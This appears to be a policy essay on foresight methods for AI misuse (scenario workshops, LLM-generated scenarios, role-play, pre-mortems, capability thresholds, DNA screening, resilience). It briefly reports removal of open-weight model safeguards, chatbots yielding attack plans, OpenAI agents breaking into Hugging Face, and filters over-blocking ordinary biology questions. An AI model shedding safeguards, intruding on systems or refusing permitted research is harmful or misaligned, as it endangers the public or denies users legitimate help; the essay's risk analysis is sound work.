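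The report considers technology that existed in 2018 or seemed plausible within five years, a period that ended in February 2023. It contains short stories as well as general expectations. In one story, criminals in eastern Europe use AI to find software flaws and release ransomware called WannaLaugh, which infects hundreds of millions of devices. Tens of millions of people pay 300 euros each. In another, a cleaning robot carrying a bomb slips in among a ministry's own robots and kills the finance minister.

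Brundage and colleagues warned that the scenarios were not definitive forecasts and that some might prove impossible within five years. They gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score. The table compares some of their expectations with evidence from the experiments and misuse records described earlier.

| Expectation in 2018 | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers use AI to automate hacking | Anthropic reported that a state-sponsored group did this in September 2025 | Right, but the reported case came after the five years |
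| AI lets less skilled people carry out harder attacks | RAND's trial found little clear benefit from 2025 chatbots, but AI agents solved all its challenges in 2026 | Probably right, but early |
| Personalised AI propaganda influences voters | Anthropic described nine influence operations in 2026, and Hackenburg and colleagues found AI highly persuasive in experiments | Attempts confirmed, effect on elections unproven |
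| States use AI surveillance against dissent | Anthropic reported that an Iran-linked operator used Claude to design parts of a domestic surveillance platform | Partly confirmed |
| One person attacks with many autonomous drones | Anthropic described Russian freelancers who had tested swarm software in simulation | Not shown |
| Attacks become harder to trace | Anthropic traced the 2025 campaign to a state-sponsored group, but nobody has publicly identified the Mexican hacker | Mixed |

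The report predicted the kinds of misuse well, especially in hacking. Its timing seems too early, but this is less certain because secret or unnoticed attacks could have happened before 2023. Brundage and colleagues also pointed out that investigators may be unable to tell whether an attack used AI rather than human labour or simple automation. The RAND trial is better evidence that the report was too early about unskilled hackers, because it tested people directly and still found little benefit almost three years after the period the report covered.

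The detailed stories were less accurate than the general expectations. Attackers have used AI to look for unknown software flaws, but none of the campaigns in Anthropic's reports resembled WannaLaugh. Even that fictional outbreak might not have met the Delphi study's financial threshold for a catastrophe, because if 30 million people had each paid 300 euros, the ransoms would have totaled 9 billion euros.

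The prediction about tracing attacks partly failed because many attackers used AI hosted by companies that can examine their requests. The 2018 report had suggested such central access as a possible safeguard, but did not account for its effect on anonymity in the forecast.

None of the scenarios involved a pathogen, although one participant worked for a biorisk organisation. The omission was defensible for the report's own five-year period, since Anthropic reported that even its 2025 models were well short of giving skilled users meaningful help with work on pathogens. But the omission would have misled anyone still using the scenarios as a checklist in 2026.

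Most of these verdicts depend on reports from Anthropic, whose head, Dario Amodei, co-wrote the 2018 report, so the forecast and the evidence are not fully independent. There is no sign that this affected the company's choice of cases, but a reviewer using police or intelligence records might reach different verdicts.

### Scenarios from language models

Scenario workshops are slow, and participants tend to run out of ideas. *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could help find a wider range of consequences. The study used the Futures Wheel, a method in which participants name the direct consequences of a development, then the consequences of those, for three rounds in total. Six AI agents did this separately, each with a different attitude to AI, from "alarmed" to "enthusiastic".

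The researchers applied the method to four products: a chatbot companion, an AI toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an imagined app for arranging assisted death. Thirty runs for each product produced between 27 and 47 distinct risks. For comparison, 42 experts and 42 members of the public did the same exercise, some of them with AI help. Other experts then rated the results.

The agents named more risks that could spread through society. Experts named fewer and typically narrower risks, but raters judged them more likely. Members of the public raised more emotionally striking concerns. Fröhling and colleagues therefore recommend using AI to broaden the list of risks and people to judge it. Seven senior specialists reviewed 85 of the agents' risks and still added 19 of their own, so the agents' list was incomplete.

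More runs would probably not have filled the gaps, because the number of new risks and benefits levelled off after about 20 runs and the agents almost never mentioned environmental effects. Switching to another model may not help much either. When three models sorted consequences into risks and benefits, they agreed with one another more closely than three human judges did (0.91 against 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement). Sorting is easier than inventing scenarios, but the result is a reason not to treat three similar models as three independent experts.

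Instructions also affected the results. In a pilot without assigned attitudes, more than 90 per cent of the consequences in the last round were harmful. A government that simply asked a model what could go wrong with a technology might get a long, alarming list that mostly reflected the model's tendencies.

The study used GPT-4.1 mini, an inexpensive model chosen partly for its speed, and newer models might do better. None of the four products involved a deliberate attack, which would also require a model to imagine an intelligent opponent. Safety filters might block some of the most relevant answers, as they did when Hugging Face tried to analyse a break-in to its own systems.

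The International Science Council also warns against having AI write scenarios by itself, because participants learn by working through the possibilities. The warning seems right for officials who will have to respond to an attack, but it matters less for the first stage of a scan, where a few good suggestions can be worth sorting through many poor ones.

### Persuasive stories and shared blind spots

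Adding details to a scenario makes it easier to imagine but less likely to come true. In one of the 2018 stories, Jackie, who manages a company's security robot, sees an online advertisement for model trains, one of her hobbies. She opens a brochure containing malware, and criminals steal her password. The general claim that attackers will use personal information to tailor their messages is at least as probable as Jackie's story, because her story is only one way it could come true.

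Each detail added to a scenario makes it less likely, just as each extra step makes an attack less likely to succeed. Yet readers can easily feel that the detailed version is more likely, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. The Centre for Future Generations gave no likelihoods for its scenarios, so that readers would take each one seriously. But readers will still form some idea of the likelihood, and without a figure they may rely on how convincing the story feels. It would be safer to ask forecasters for the probability of the event alone, without the story's details, before they read the story.

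Participants also tend to share assumptions. More than a third of those listed at the 2017 workshop had an Oxford affiliation. One participant, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, later advised the Centre for Future Generations, whose other advisers included people from Forethought and 80,000 Hours. These people know the subject well, but agreement between connected projects is weaker evidence than agreement between groups that had never met. Wintle and colleagues recommend asking the public for ideas as well as inviting experts. For AI misuse, hospital engineers and fraud investigators might notice practical weaknesses that researchers overlook.

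The most serious gap is that hardly anyone checks whether foresight changes decisions. Wintle and colleagues knew of no test of how well horizon scans inform policy, and the scans' influence is hard to trace because officials draw on many sources. In one convincing case they describe, an online scanning system used by the Australian government picked up a report of oyster herpes virus at a British farm that had bought used equipment from an infected French farm. Australia then began requiring all used aquaculture equipment to be decontaminated on arrival.

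A more systematic test would be fairly cheap. Organisers could ask officials to divide an imaginary security budget, then give a randomly chosen half of them a set of scenarios and the rest an ordinary briefing of the same length. Everyone would then divide the budget again. This would show whether the scenarios changed people's choices, though only later events could show whether the new choices were better.

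## Role-play exercises and pre-mortems

In a role-play exercise, people take the parts of ministers, executives or attackers and make their own decisions, usually without knowing what the others are planning. In a written scenario, by contrast, the writer decides how everyone behaves. In a pre-mortem, a group assumes that a disaster has already happened and works back to the mistakes that caused it. Both methods can expose weaknesses in a plan before an attacker finds them, but they can't be used to estimate how likely an attack is.

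### How a role-play exercise runs

A good exercise needs a situation in which several people must act and none of them knows everything. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on the American government's ability to detect and respond to AI-related threats, describes such a situation. In it, an AI company plans to publish the parameters of a powerful model. Its scientists have tested the model for dangerous abilities, but its leaders think the risks are overblown and strongly favor open release. About 20 scientists at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed, study the danger of AI-assisted weapons. National security officials have had several briefings.

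The paper presents this as a written scenario. An organiser could turn it into a game by adding five elements, whose details are invented here for illustration.

- **Roles.** One player runs the company, another leads its scientists, a third heads the government institute and a fourth advises the president. A fifth could play a terrorist group. Each has goals and a list of powers.
- **Hidden information.** The chief scientist knows that one test gave an alarming result, which may be an error. The adviser knows that the police are watching people who tried to buy laboratory equipment. Neither knows what the other knows.
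- **Turns.** Each turn represents a week. The players talk, in private if they like, and then submit their decisions.
- **A referee.** Someone decides what follows from those decisions, such as whether a court blocks the release, using fixed rules, expert judgement or dice.
- **A debrief.** Afterwards, the players reveal what they knew and explain their choices. The organiser can then compare when each warning was available with when somebody acted on it.

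Readers of the written scenario learn that the executives are sceptical, but not whether the chief scientist would go to the government without permission or how long the institute would wait for firmer proof. In a role-play, a player who tries to order a stop to the release might also discover that nobody at the table has the legal power to do so, a gap that a reader could easily miss.

A tabletop exercise is a simpler version in which participants usually play their own roles and talk through their response as an organiser announces new events. It is a good way to test whether a hospital and a health ministry can work together, but a poor way to test what happens when an attacker adapts, because nobody plays the attacker.

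Role-play is most useful when each side's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. The earlier calculation about a first strike, for example, depends on *q*, the chance that the rival will attack. A written scenario can include a value for *q*, but players in a role-play have to infer it from each other's moves as a deadline approaches. If one side disperses its missiles to protect them, the other may think it is preparing to attack, and *q* then rises on both sides even though neither wanted a war.

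### Avin's case for role-play

*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) compares ways of thinking about the future of AI, including novels, expert books, surveys, workshops, video games and role-play. Avin points out that most of these leave the audience passive. War games put participants in opposing roles, which can reveal strategies nobody had planned and new opportunities to cooperate.

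In his survey, Avin found few role-plays about AI, and thought the available hobby games might share the faults of fiction, such as a preference for extremes. He called for realistic games that draw on data and on the results of other methods. This led directly to Intelligence Rising, a role-play game about the future of AI that he helped develop. He therefore has a stake in the method, though he wrote the survey before the game existed.

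He also warns that gaps in a group's knowledge can slow or derail a game, and that its quality depends heavily on the available expertise and the people running it. In a game about a cyberattack, for instance, the players may not know how long a hospital can work without its network. The referee then has to guess, and the players may draw a lesson that depends entirely on that guess.

### What the designers decide in advance

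Designers also choose the threat that players face. In 2016, 148 students from American war colleges played an annual military game remotely for weeks before a five-day finale. The Nation's *These Documents Reveal a Bizarre War Game Being Played by the Pentagon* describes one scripted attack, in which a fictional terrorist group fires a missile from a drone at a military headquarters in Florida in May 2020. The organisers meant the material to be a plausible picture of major trends, but said it was "not intended to be an actual prediction of events".

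The Nation objects that the script stoked fear of foreign terrorists, especially Muslims. Whether or not that is fair, the script fixed the enemy in advance, so the students' decisions could not correct a mistaken choice. A separate team of attackers, free to choose its own targets and methods, would reduce this problem, though the referee would still limit what the team could do.

A single session is also weak evidence about how people usually behave. Suppose the players in one game end up at war. If *n* independent groups play the same game and all of them go to war, the lowest underlying frequency of war compatible with that result, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, is

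0.05^(1/*n*).

This is 5 per cent for one group, so the outcome could be a fluke, and 74 per cent for ten groups. Even with ten groups, the figure would apply only to the sort of people who played, and students may take risks that a real president would not. Repeating the exercise is also hard, since Avin notes that experts are reluctant to give up the time for even one workshop.

### A day of scenarios in Ottawa

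On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held a workshop on AI and national security with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives attended. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

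*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes how the organisers combined three uncertainties: how fast AI progresses (five rates), whether people can control it, and whether there are many leading developers, two or one. This gave 30 combinations. The organisers chose five scenarios for 2030, favouring extreme ones because governments tend to neglect them. Three of the five involve superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at most or all mental tasks.

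| Scenario | State of AI in 2030 | Some of the participants' concerns |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Little better than today, but more reliable and widely used | Individuals and small groups can do harm that used to require expertise |
| Precarious Precipice | Better than people at many tasks, but not all | Easier cyber, chemical and biological attacks in societies weakened by job losses and distrust |
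| Hypercompetition | Rival companies or states each control a superintelligence | Cyberwar, and pre-emptive action by a side that misjudges its position |
| Hyperpower | One company or state controls the only superintelligence | A nuclear first strike by a rival, or a coup in the leading country |
| Rogue ASI | Nobody can control superintelligence | Human extinction, which would be misalignment rather than misuse |

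The first scenario is the most useful for thinking about near-term misuse because it requires no technical breakthrough. Participants thought wider adoption alone would transform national security, and they worried that security services might be too slow to notice the change.

In the Hyperpower discussion, some participants argued that perception mattered more than the technology itself. If a country merely appeared close to superintelligence, a rival might attack before the gap grew too wide. This fear is plausible, but it is only the participants' opinion. The workshop was a guided group discussion, and nobody had to play the rival's leader and decide whether to attack. A role-play could test the idea by giving one player an unconfirmed report of a breakthrough and another a reason to bluff.

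The participants' views also reflected where they came from. When they imagined China with the only superintelligence, some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen", and no one identified any benefits. When they imagined the United States with it, they discussed possible benefits as well as dangers. Several people described the United States as Canada's ally, and when someone asked whether that might change, some suggested hoping to be on its good side. The technology was the same in both scenarios, so the contrast came from the participants' opinions of the two governments. A similar workshop in Beijing or Brasília would probably have produced a different list of dangers.

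Cass-Beggs and da Mota call their findings preliminary and their report neither authoritative nor comprehensive. Their main conclusion is that governments must prepare for the full range of scenarios, including superintelligence within five years. They argue that even a 5 per cent chance would make it irresponsible to have no plan. The 5 per cent is an example. The workshop took each scenario as given, so it could not have estimated the real figure.

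They divide possible policies into "no regrets" measures, which would help in most of the scenarios, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. The first group includes better reporting of AI incidents and stronger defences against new pathogens. They suggest that governments may need to implement both groups as soon as possible, and consider the cost modest compared with the danger. That is persuasive for the first group, but the necessary bets can conflict. The bet for AI Stall is to promote rapid adoption by removing regulatory obstacles, while Precarious Precipice may call for international limits on AI adoption. A government can't fully carry out both at once, though it can prepare for both.

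### How a pre-mortem works

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the pre-mortem as a check on business plans. The leader tells the group to imagine that the plan has failed badly. Everyone separately writes down reasons for the failure, the group collects them, and the planners revise the plan where they can.

Assuming that a plan has failed makes it easier to criticize. People who have worked on a plan for months may hesitate to say that it could fail, particularly in front of the person in charge. Once the leader announces that it has failed, their task is to explain why. Suppose a health ministry imagines that its response to an engineered epidemic came too late. One official might write that the first laboratory had no weekend contact at the ministry, and another that two agencies each expected the other to order vaccines. Both problems are easy to fix but unlikely to appear in a risk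 model.

A pre-mortem is quicker than a role-play because it needs no opponent. But it reveals only the failures its participants can imagine, and they can blame the disaster on whatever they already believed was wrong.

### The first major AI-enabled attack

The computer scientist Stephen Casper and his co-authors have applied the pre-mortem method to terrorism. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 15 October 2026, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It outlines two hypothetical attacks as illustrations and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first real one may occur.

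In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Casper explained that the project aims to help prevent the attack or, if it happens anyway, to speed up an informed debate so that governments can prevent a second or third. The project defines a major attack as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars in damage, figures chosen because some laws on advanced AI use them. Fifty deaths is one two-thousandth of the lowest threshold in the forecasting studies, so the attack could be far smaller than a global catastrophe.

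Casper says the developers' role depends on who controls the model. A company that keeps its model's parameters private can remove dangerous biology from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor conversations and restrict suspicious users. He thinks a model with all these protections is very secure, but not perfectly secure. A company that skips some of them therefore takes an avoidable risk.

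With an open-weight model, the developer loses most of this control. Casper estimates that someone who downloads one could remove its safeguards, or strengthen its harmful abilities, for a few thousand dollars at most. Many attackers wouldn't need to, because other people upload altered copies. He says that a search of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, turns up about 15,000 models that users have trained not to refuse requests. Distributors matter here because they decide which copies to host. The count is a limited measure of the risk, though, because it doesn't separate models that could help with an attack from those too weak to be useful.

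Casper describes governments' task as making catastrophic incidents less frequent and easier to endure. By that standard, a government could fail, for example by leaving hospitals unable to work offline, even if no regulation would have stopped the attack.

Casper's confidence in the best safeguards may be justified for biology, where companies have concentrated their efforts, but it is harder to justify for other attacks. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, US government investigators got viable plans for bombings and attacks on the electricity grid from all four leading chatbots they tried.

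### What would prove the predictions wrong

A prediction is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it is false. It helps to specify that observation beforehand, because people can reinterpret almost any vague statement afterwards. The table applies this test to four expectations that Casper gave in the interview. These four should not be taken as a list of the paper's nine.

| Expectation | What would count against it | Main difficulty |
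|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model may match Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol at hacking by about Christmas 2026 | No open model does as well on the same tests by then | People must agree on the tests |
| The spread of such abilities will be a shock to cybersecurity | Losses and disruption stay near their earlier trend after such a model appears | Many attacks go unreported |
| The first major attack will probably involve an open-weight model or a poorly protected closed one | The attackers used a closed model that independent testers had already rated as well protected | Any model that helped an attacker may look poorly protected afterwards |
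| A major attack will happen eventually | Nothing, because there is no deadline | Not falsifiable as stated |

The first expectation is the easiest to check and can be checked without an attack. Casper bases it on the record of open models, which have stayed about six months behind closed ones. If it proves right, defenders will know that they have little time, but not whether terrorists will use the model.

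The third would be hard to judge even after an attack, because investigators are less likely to find evidence of an open model run privately than of a closed one whose owner keeps records. The first attack recognised as AI-enabled could therefore involve a closed model even if an earlier attack had used an open one.

Predictions about how an attack will occur also apply only if one occurs, so ten years without an attack would neither confirm nor refute them. A few errors would not discredit the rest of the analysis. If the nine predictions were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of being right, there would be only a 13 per cent chance that all nine were right (0.8⁹).

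### Attacks that the pre-mortem leaves out

The Belfer paper covers cyber, biological and chemical attacks, the dangers AI companies and government institutes test for most. An AI-assisted bombing that killed 60 people would pass the threshold for deaths but fall outside that scope. Breaking Defense recommends that AI companies give conventional attacks similar importance, including by hiring terrorism experts. Terrorists have often used guns and bombs, so the omission is serious for anyone using the Belfer paper to plan against terrorism in general. It matters less for global catastrophe, because bombs don't spread from victim to victim.

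A pre-mortem about a single dramatic event can also miss gradual change. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the American think tank CSIS, expects AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". If AI makes many ordinary attacks slightly deadlier, there may never be a clear first case to investigate. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* objects that people often base their fears on speculative worst cases instead of demonstrated use.

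That objection is a good reason not to treat an imagined attack as a forecast, but a weaker reason not to imagine one. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that the main limitation of current risk analysis is its failure to list the possible catastrophes whose probabilities could be estimated. They blame this partly on the "Lucretius problem", the habit of inferring future dangers only from past experience. They propose generating and refining catastrophic scenarios systematically. Role-plays and pre-mortems could supply some of those scenarios, and forecasters could then estimate their probabilities.

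A government needs both kinds of work to decide how much to spend. Suppose officials conclude from a pre-mortem that 60 per cent of major AI-enabled attacks would depend on a weakness they could remove. If the yearly chance of an attack is 5 per cent, removing the weakness could lower it to 2 per cent, provided that attackers don't switch to another method. If the yearly chance is 0.05 per cent, the same measure could lower it to 0.02 per cent. The measure is worth a hundred times as much in the first case, but officials cannot learn from the pre-mortem which case they are in.

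## How foresight is used to reduce the harm

Officials who cannot tell how likely an attack is can still decide in advance what evidence would make them act. They name a threat, choose an early sign they can measure, set the level at which they will respond, make someone responsible for the response and later check that it happened. Companies and governments have taken several of these steps against AI misuse, mostly in biology and cybersecurity, but their checks on whether the response happened are often weak.

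### From a warning to a response

The table follows one biological threat through the five steps. The trigger and the responses are invented for illustration.

| Step | Decision in this example |
|---|---|
| Name the threat | A person with no laboratory training uses AI to make a contagious virus |
| Choose a measurable sign | The share of novices with AI who complete the central tasks in a repeat of Active Site's laboratory trial |
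| Fix the trigger | 10 per cent |
| Assign the response | AI developers limit detailed virology help to vetted users, and a government agency makes DNA suppliers check every order |
| Check that it happened | Independent testers ask for help without being vetted, and place harmless test orders |

The trigger has to be well below the level that officials consider intolerable, because AI keeps improving while they prepare. If the sign doubles every *T* months and the response takes *L* months to work, the highest safe trigger is

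trigger = intolerable level / 2^(*L*/*T*).

Suppose officials consider a success rate of 40 per cent intolerable, the rate doubles every year and the response takes two years. The trigger should then be 10 per cent, or 5 per cent if running the trial and publishing the result takes another year. Active Site's participants were already close to 5 per cent in 2025, with or without AI, so a trigger that low could be reached without AI having added anything.

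Chance also affects the result of a trial of that size. Suppose officials act when at least 8 of 77 people with AI succeed. If the true success rate is 5 per cent, they have a 4 per cent chance of acting on a false alarm. If the true rate is 10 per cent, they would fail to act about half the time.

It would be better to use a quick test to trigger a slower one. A virology test is cheap to run, and a high score could oblige a developer to pay for a laboratory trial and take inexpensive precautions in the meantime. The developer would wait for the trial's result before deciding on more expensive measures.

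Under the US government's July 2026 policy on high-risk biological research, a White House office will convene a group from several agencies to monitor advances where AI and biology meet (Wain-Hobson, 2026, *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*). The group will be more useful if the agencies agree beforehand which findings they must act on.

### Thresholds in developers' frameworks

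AI companies set capability thresholds, and when a model reaches one, the company is supposed to have stronger safeguards ready. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model at High must have safeguards before release, and a model at Critical must also have them during development. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

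OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls. It confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, and began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

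The threshold therefore changed what OpenAI did. But the company chose the tests, judged the results and decided its safeguards were good enough. Its agents had also broken into Hugging Face seven weeks before the designation, which was a much clearer warning than a test score.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both can be true because a model that helps with known weapons may not help with novel ones. No single score separates the two levels, so the decision depends heavily on who makes it.

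Outside review can make such judgements more credible. According to Homeland Security Newswire, SecureBio examined the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and called its review the first of its kind. The review is a useful check, but a non-profit reviewer has no power to stop a release.

A company can also change its promises. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one overtake it. However, if two companies are level and both follow this rule, neither pauses because neither has a lead, so the rule gives the least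 protection when the race is closest.

### The European duty to write scenarios

The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The chapter on safety and security asks developers of the most advanced models to identify the severe risks their models pose and write scenarios for each risk. They then use the scenarios to work out how harm could occur, estimate its probability and severity, and compare the risk with levels they set beforehand. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act's underlying duties bind companies either way.

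A developer that writes a scenario in which a criminal uses its model against a hospital has to work out which abilities the criminal would need, and can then test the model for them. But developers largely decide how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed to make them, so a company could choose ones that its existing safeguards handle well. Having outside specialists write some of the scenarios would make that harder. The specialists could also cover the seizure of power, which is not among the code's four specified risks.

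### Checks on orders for DNA

Someone who designs a pathogen on a computer still has to obtain physical material, which gives governments a chance to intervene outside the AI model. A company that makes synthetic DNA can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and ask who the customer is. This screening grew out of events more than foresight. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002 and describes what followed as a series of reactive steps.

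In April 2024 the White House told researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen orders, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies. A presidential order of 5 May 2025 then told agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement was late, and the rules remained uncertain. In *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, Ram (2026) warned on 2 October that suppliers had eleven days to start catching sequences by their dangerous function as well as by their resemblance to listed ones, and the promised guidance had not appeared.

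The White House issued the new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it works. Federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The machines must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

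The policy is strongest on the final step, checking. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test screening systems and suppliers by posing as an attacker, whereas the old framework relied largely on suppliers' own declarations. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

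Scientists have welcomed the policy but found gaps in it, according to 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT objects that it exempts short pieces of DNA and privately funded customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that it does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use, or ways of altering DNA without synthesizing it from scratch. NIST may also lack the money to do the work quickly.

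The measure will not take full effect until October 2027, about 29 months after the presidential order. If AI's ability doubled every year, it would grow more than fivefold in that time.

Good screening coverage matters because an attacker needs only one careless supplier. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation, has set four targets for 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). More than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. An attacker should be unable to tell which suppliers might let an order through, and legitimate customers should still get DNA cheaply and easily.

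Suppose that 80 per cent of suppliers screen, and that 90 per cent of those recognise a dangerous order. An attacker who picks a supplier at random gets the order through with probability

1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28 per cent.

An attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen orders succeeds every time. An attacker who has to guess has a 28 per cent chance with each supplier, which rises to 63 per cent over three attempts (1 − 0.72³) if suppliers don't tell each other about refused orders. Keeping the identity of weak suppliers secret and reporting refused orders promptly are therefore as important as the screening software.

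Many DNA suppliers want a law that binds all of them. Gammack, who heads a DNA company, argues in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a supplier can win business by skipping biosecurity checks. The argument is sound, although such companies would gain from rules that burden their cheaper rivals. Researchers, technologists and former White House officials asked for the same kind of law in GEN's *Open Letter* (3 June 2026), and bipartisan bills are before both chambers of Congress.

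Even a complete American law would not cover suppliers in other countries. China has about 34 per cent of the world's suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which proposes putting screening on the agenda for talks between the US and China. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign companies may adopt American standards to sell to American customers. That could work for large exporters, but it is unlikely to work for suppliers that sell only in their own country.

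### Limiting the damage

Measures that reduce the harm from an attack work regardless of who the attacker is or which model they used. They also help against natural epidemics and ordinary software faults, so the money spent on them is not wasted if no AI-enabled attack comes. This is the main argument for resilience, and it doesn't depend on an accurate forecast.

Measures that are each too weak to stop an outbreak can stop it together. Suppose each person infected with a new virus would infect two others on average. Cleaner indoor air that prevents 30 per cent of infections lowers this to 1.4, but the outbreak still grows. If masks prevent 30 per cent of the remaining infections, the figure falls to 0.98 and the outbreak eventually dies out.

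Britain has put money into this approach. HM Treasury's press release *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (24 October 2026) announced a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative, including £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that the other £65 million will pay for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures.

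The lab will be an independent non-profit. According to Hindustan Times, one of the lab's two objectives is to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The government's description, which appears in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, puts earlier detection of outbreaks and faster development of vaccines and treatments first.

Up to £200 million of the £300 million that some headlines report for the lab is computing, model credits, access and technical support from OpenAI and Anthropic. These contributions may be valuable to scientists, but they make the lab partly dependent on two companies whose models contribute to the danger, so its advice on regulating them would need independent scrutiny.

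Britain is also adding facilities that are at least as necessary as an AI lab, including the factories that faster vaccine design depends on. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* (2026) records the opening of a Moderna centre at Harwell that can manufacture mRNA vaccines, and a promise to invest in a network of national biosecurity centres.

*The AI shift in cyber risk*, published by the Five Eyes cyber security agencies on 22 June 2026, was the year's main official warning on cybersecurity. The heads of the agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States wrote that they expected the most advanced models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. They put the timeline at months rather than years.

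Anadolu reported the agencies' statement as a warning that models capable of highly sophisticated attacks on governments and infrastructure could emerge within months, which is more specific than what the agencies said. The agencies gave no probability and defined no event, so nobody can score the warning as a forecast. They also published no evidence, though they may have some that is secret.

Their advice is useful even if they were wrong about the timing. They told organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install security updates faster, deal with unsupported equipment, limit access to critical systems, and rehearse for a breach. They acknowledge that none of these measures is new.

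Installing updates quickly has become more urgent because AI can shorten the time attackers need to learn how to exploit a flaw. If an organisation takes 30 days to install an update, and attackers take 20 days to learn how to exploit the flaw, the organisation is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 2 days, the exposure rises to 28 days. To get back to 10, the organisation would have to install the update within 12 days.

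AI from OpenAI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Paul reports in *UK to build £300m AI 'biosecurity lab' to defend against future pandemics* that 32 British government services went offline in October while staff dealt with the problem, and that the National Cyber Security Centre worked with OpenAI to contain it. Eastern Eye found no reports of a successful attack at that point. Acting quickly seems to have let the defenders move before any attackers did, but it meant interrupting public services.

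Britain is also spending £70 million on a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy. In a separate announcement, the government offered £90 million to strengthen the defences of small and medium-sized businesses. Those businesses probably need the help most, because many have nobody whose job is to install updates.

### Acting early or waiting for proof

Bengio and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma between acting too early and acting too late. The right choice depends partly on whether a clear warning will come in time. Waiting is reasonable if it will, but disastrous if the first clear sign is the attack itself.

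Let *p* be the yearly chance of an attack, *H* the harm, *r* the share of that harm a measure would prevent, and *w* the chance that a clear warning comes early enough to adopt the measure then. If the cost of acting after a warning is small enough to ignore, acting now is worth a yearly cost *c* when

*p* × *r* × *H* × (1 − *w*) > *c*.

Suppose that *p* is 0.5 per cent, *r* is one half, *H* is 1 trillion dollars and the measure costs 1 billion dollars a year. If a timely warning is 80 per cent likely, acting now is worth 0.5 billion dollars a year, which is less than the measure costs, so the government should wait. If a timely warning is 20 per cent likely, acting now is worth 2 billion dollars a year, so the government should act.

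This favours acting early in biology, where a small group might leave few traces before a release, and gives more reason to wait where abilities grow in public view and the response is quick. However, few measures against AI misuse are quick, as the American policy on DNA orders shows.

It also matters whether a decision can be undone. A company can loosen a filter that blocks too much, but it cannot recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. When the evidence is poor, there is a good case for temporary limits with a review date and for more caution about irreversible releases.

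### The cost to useful research

Restrictions hamper legitimate work. Hindustan Times reports that when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its safety filters blocked many ordinary biology questions. An update in August cut these mistaken blocks by about 85 per cent, and in September the company began giving vetted life scientists more access.

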